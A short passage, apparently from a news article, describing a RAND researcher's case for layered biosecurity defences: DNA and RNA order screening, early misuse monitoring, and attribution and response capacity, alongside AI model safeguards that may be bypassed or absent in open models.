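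Guerra assumes someone will eventually get round any single safeguard, and her team at RAND proposes defences at other stages too. Companies that make DNA and RNA to order can screen customers' requests, monitoring can detect misuse early, and governments can prepare to respond to an attack and trace who was behind it. She thinks model safeguards might stop a lone actor but would not slow a sophisticated state weapons programme, though early detection and the threat of being identified might deter one. Screening DNA orders also works whichever model the customer used, including an open one with no probe.
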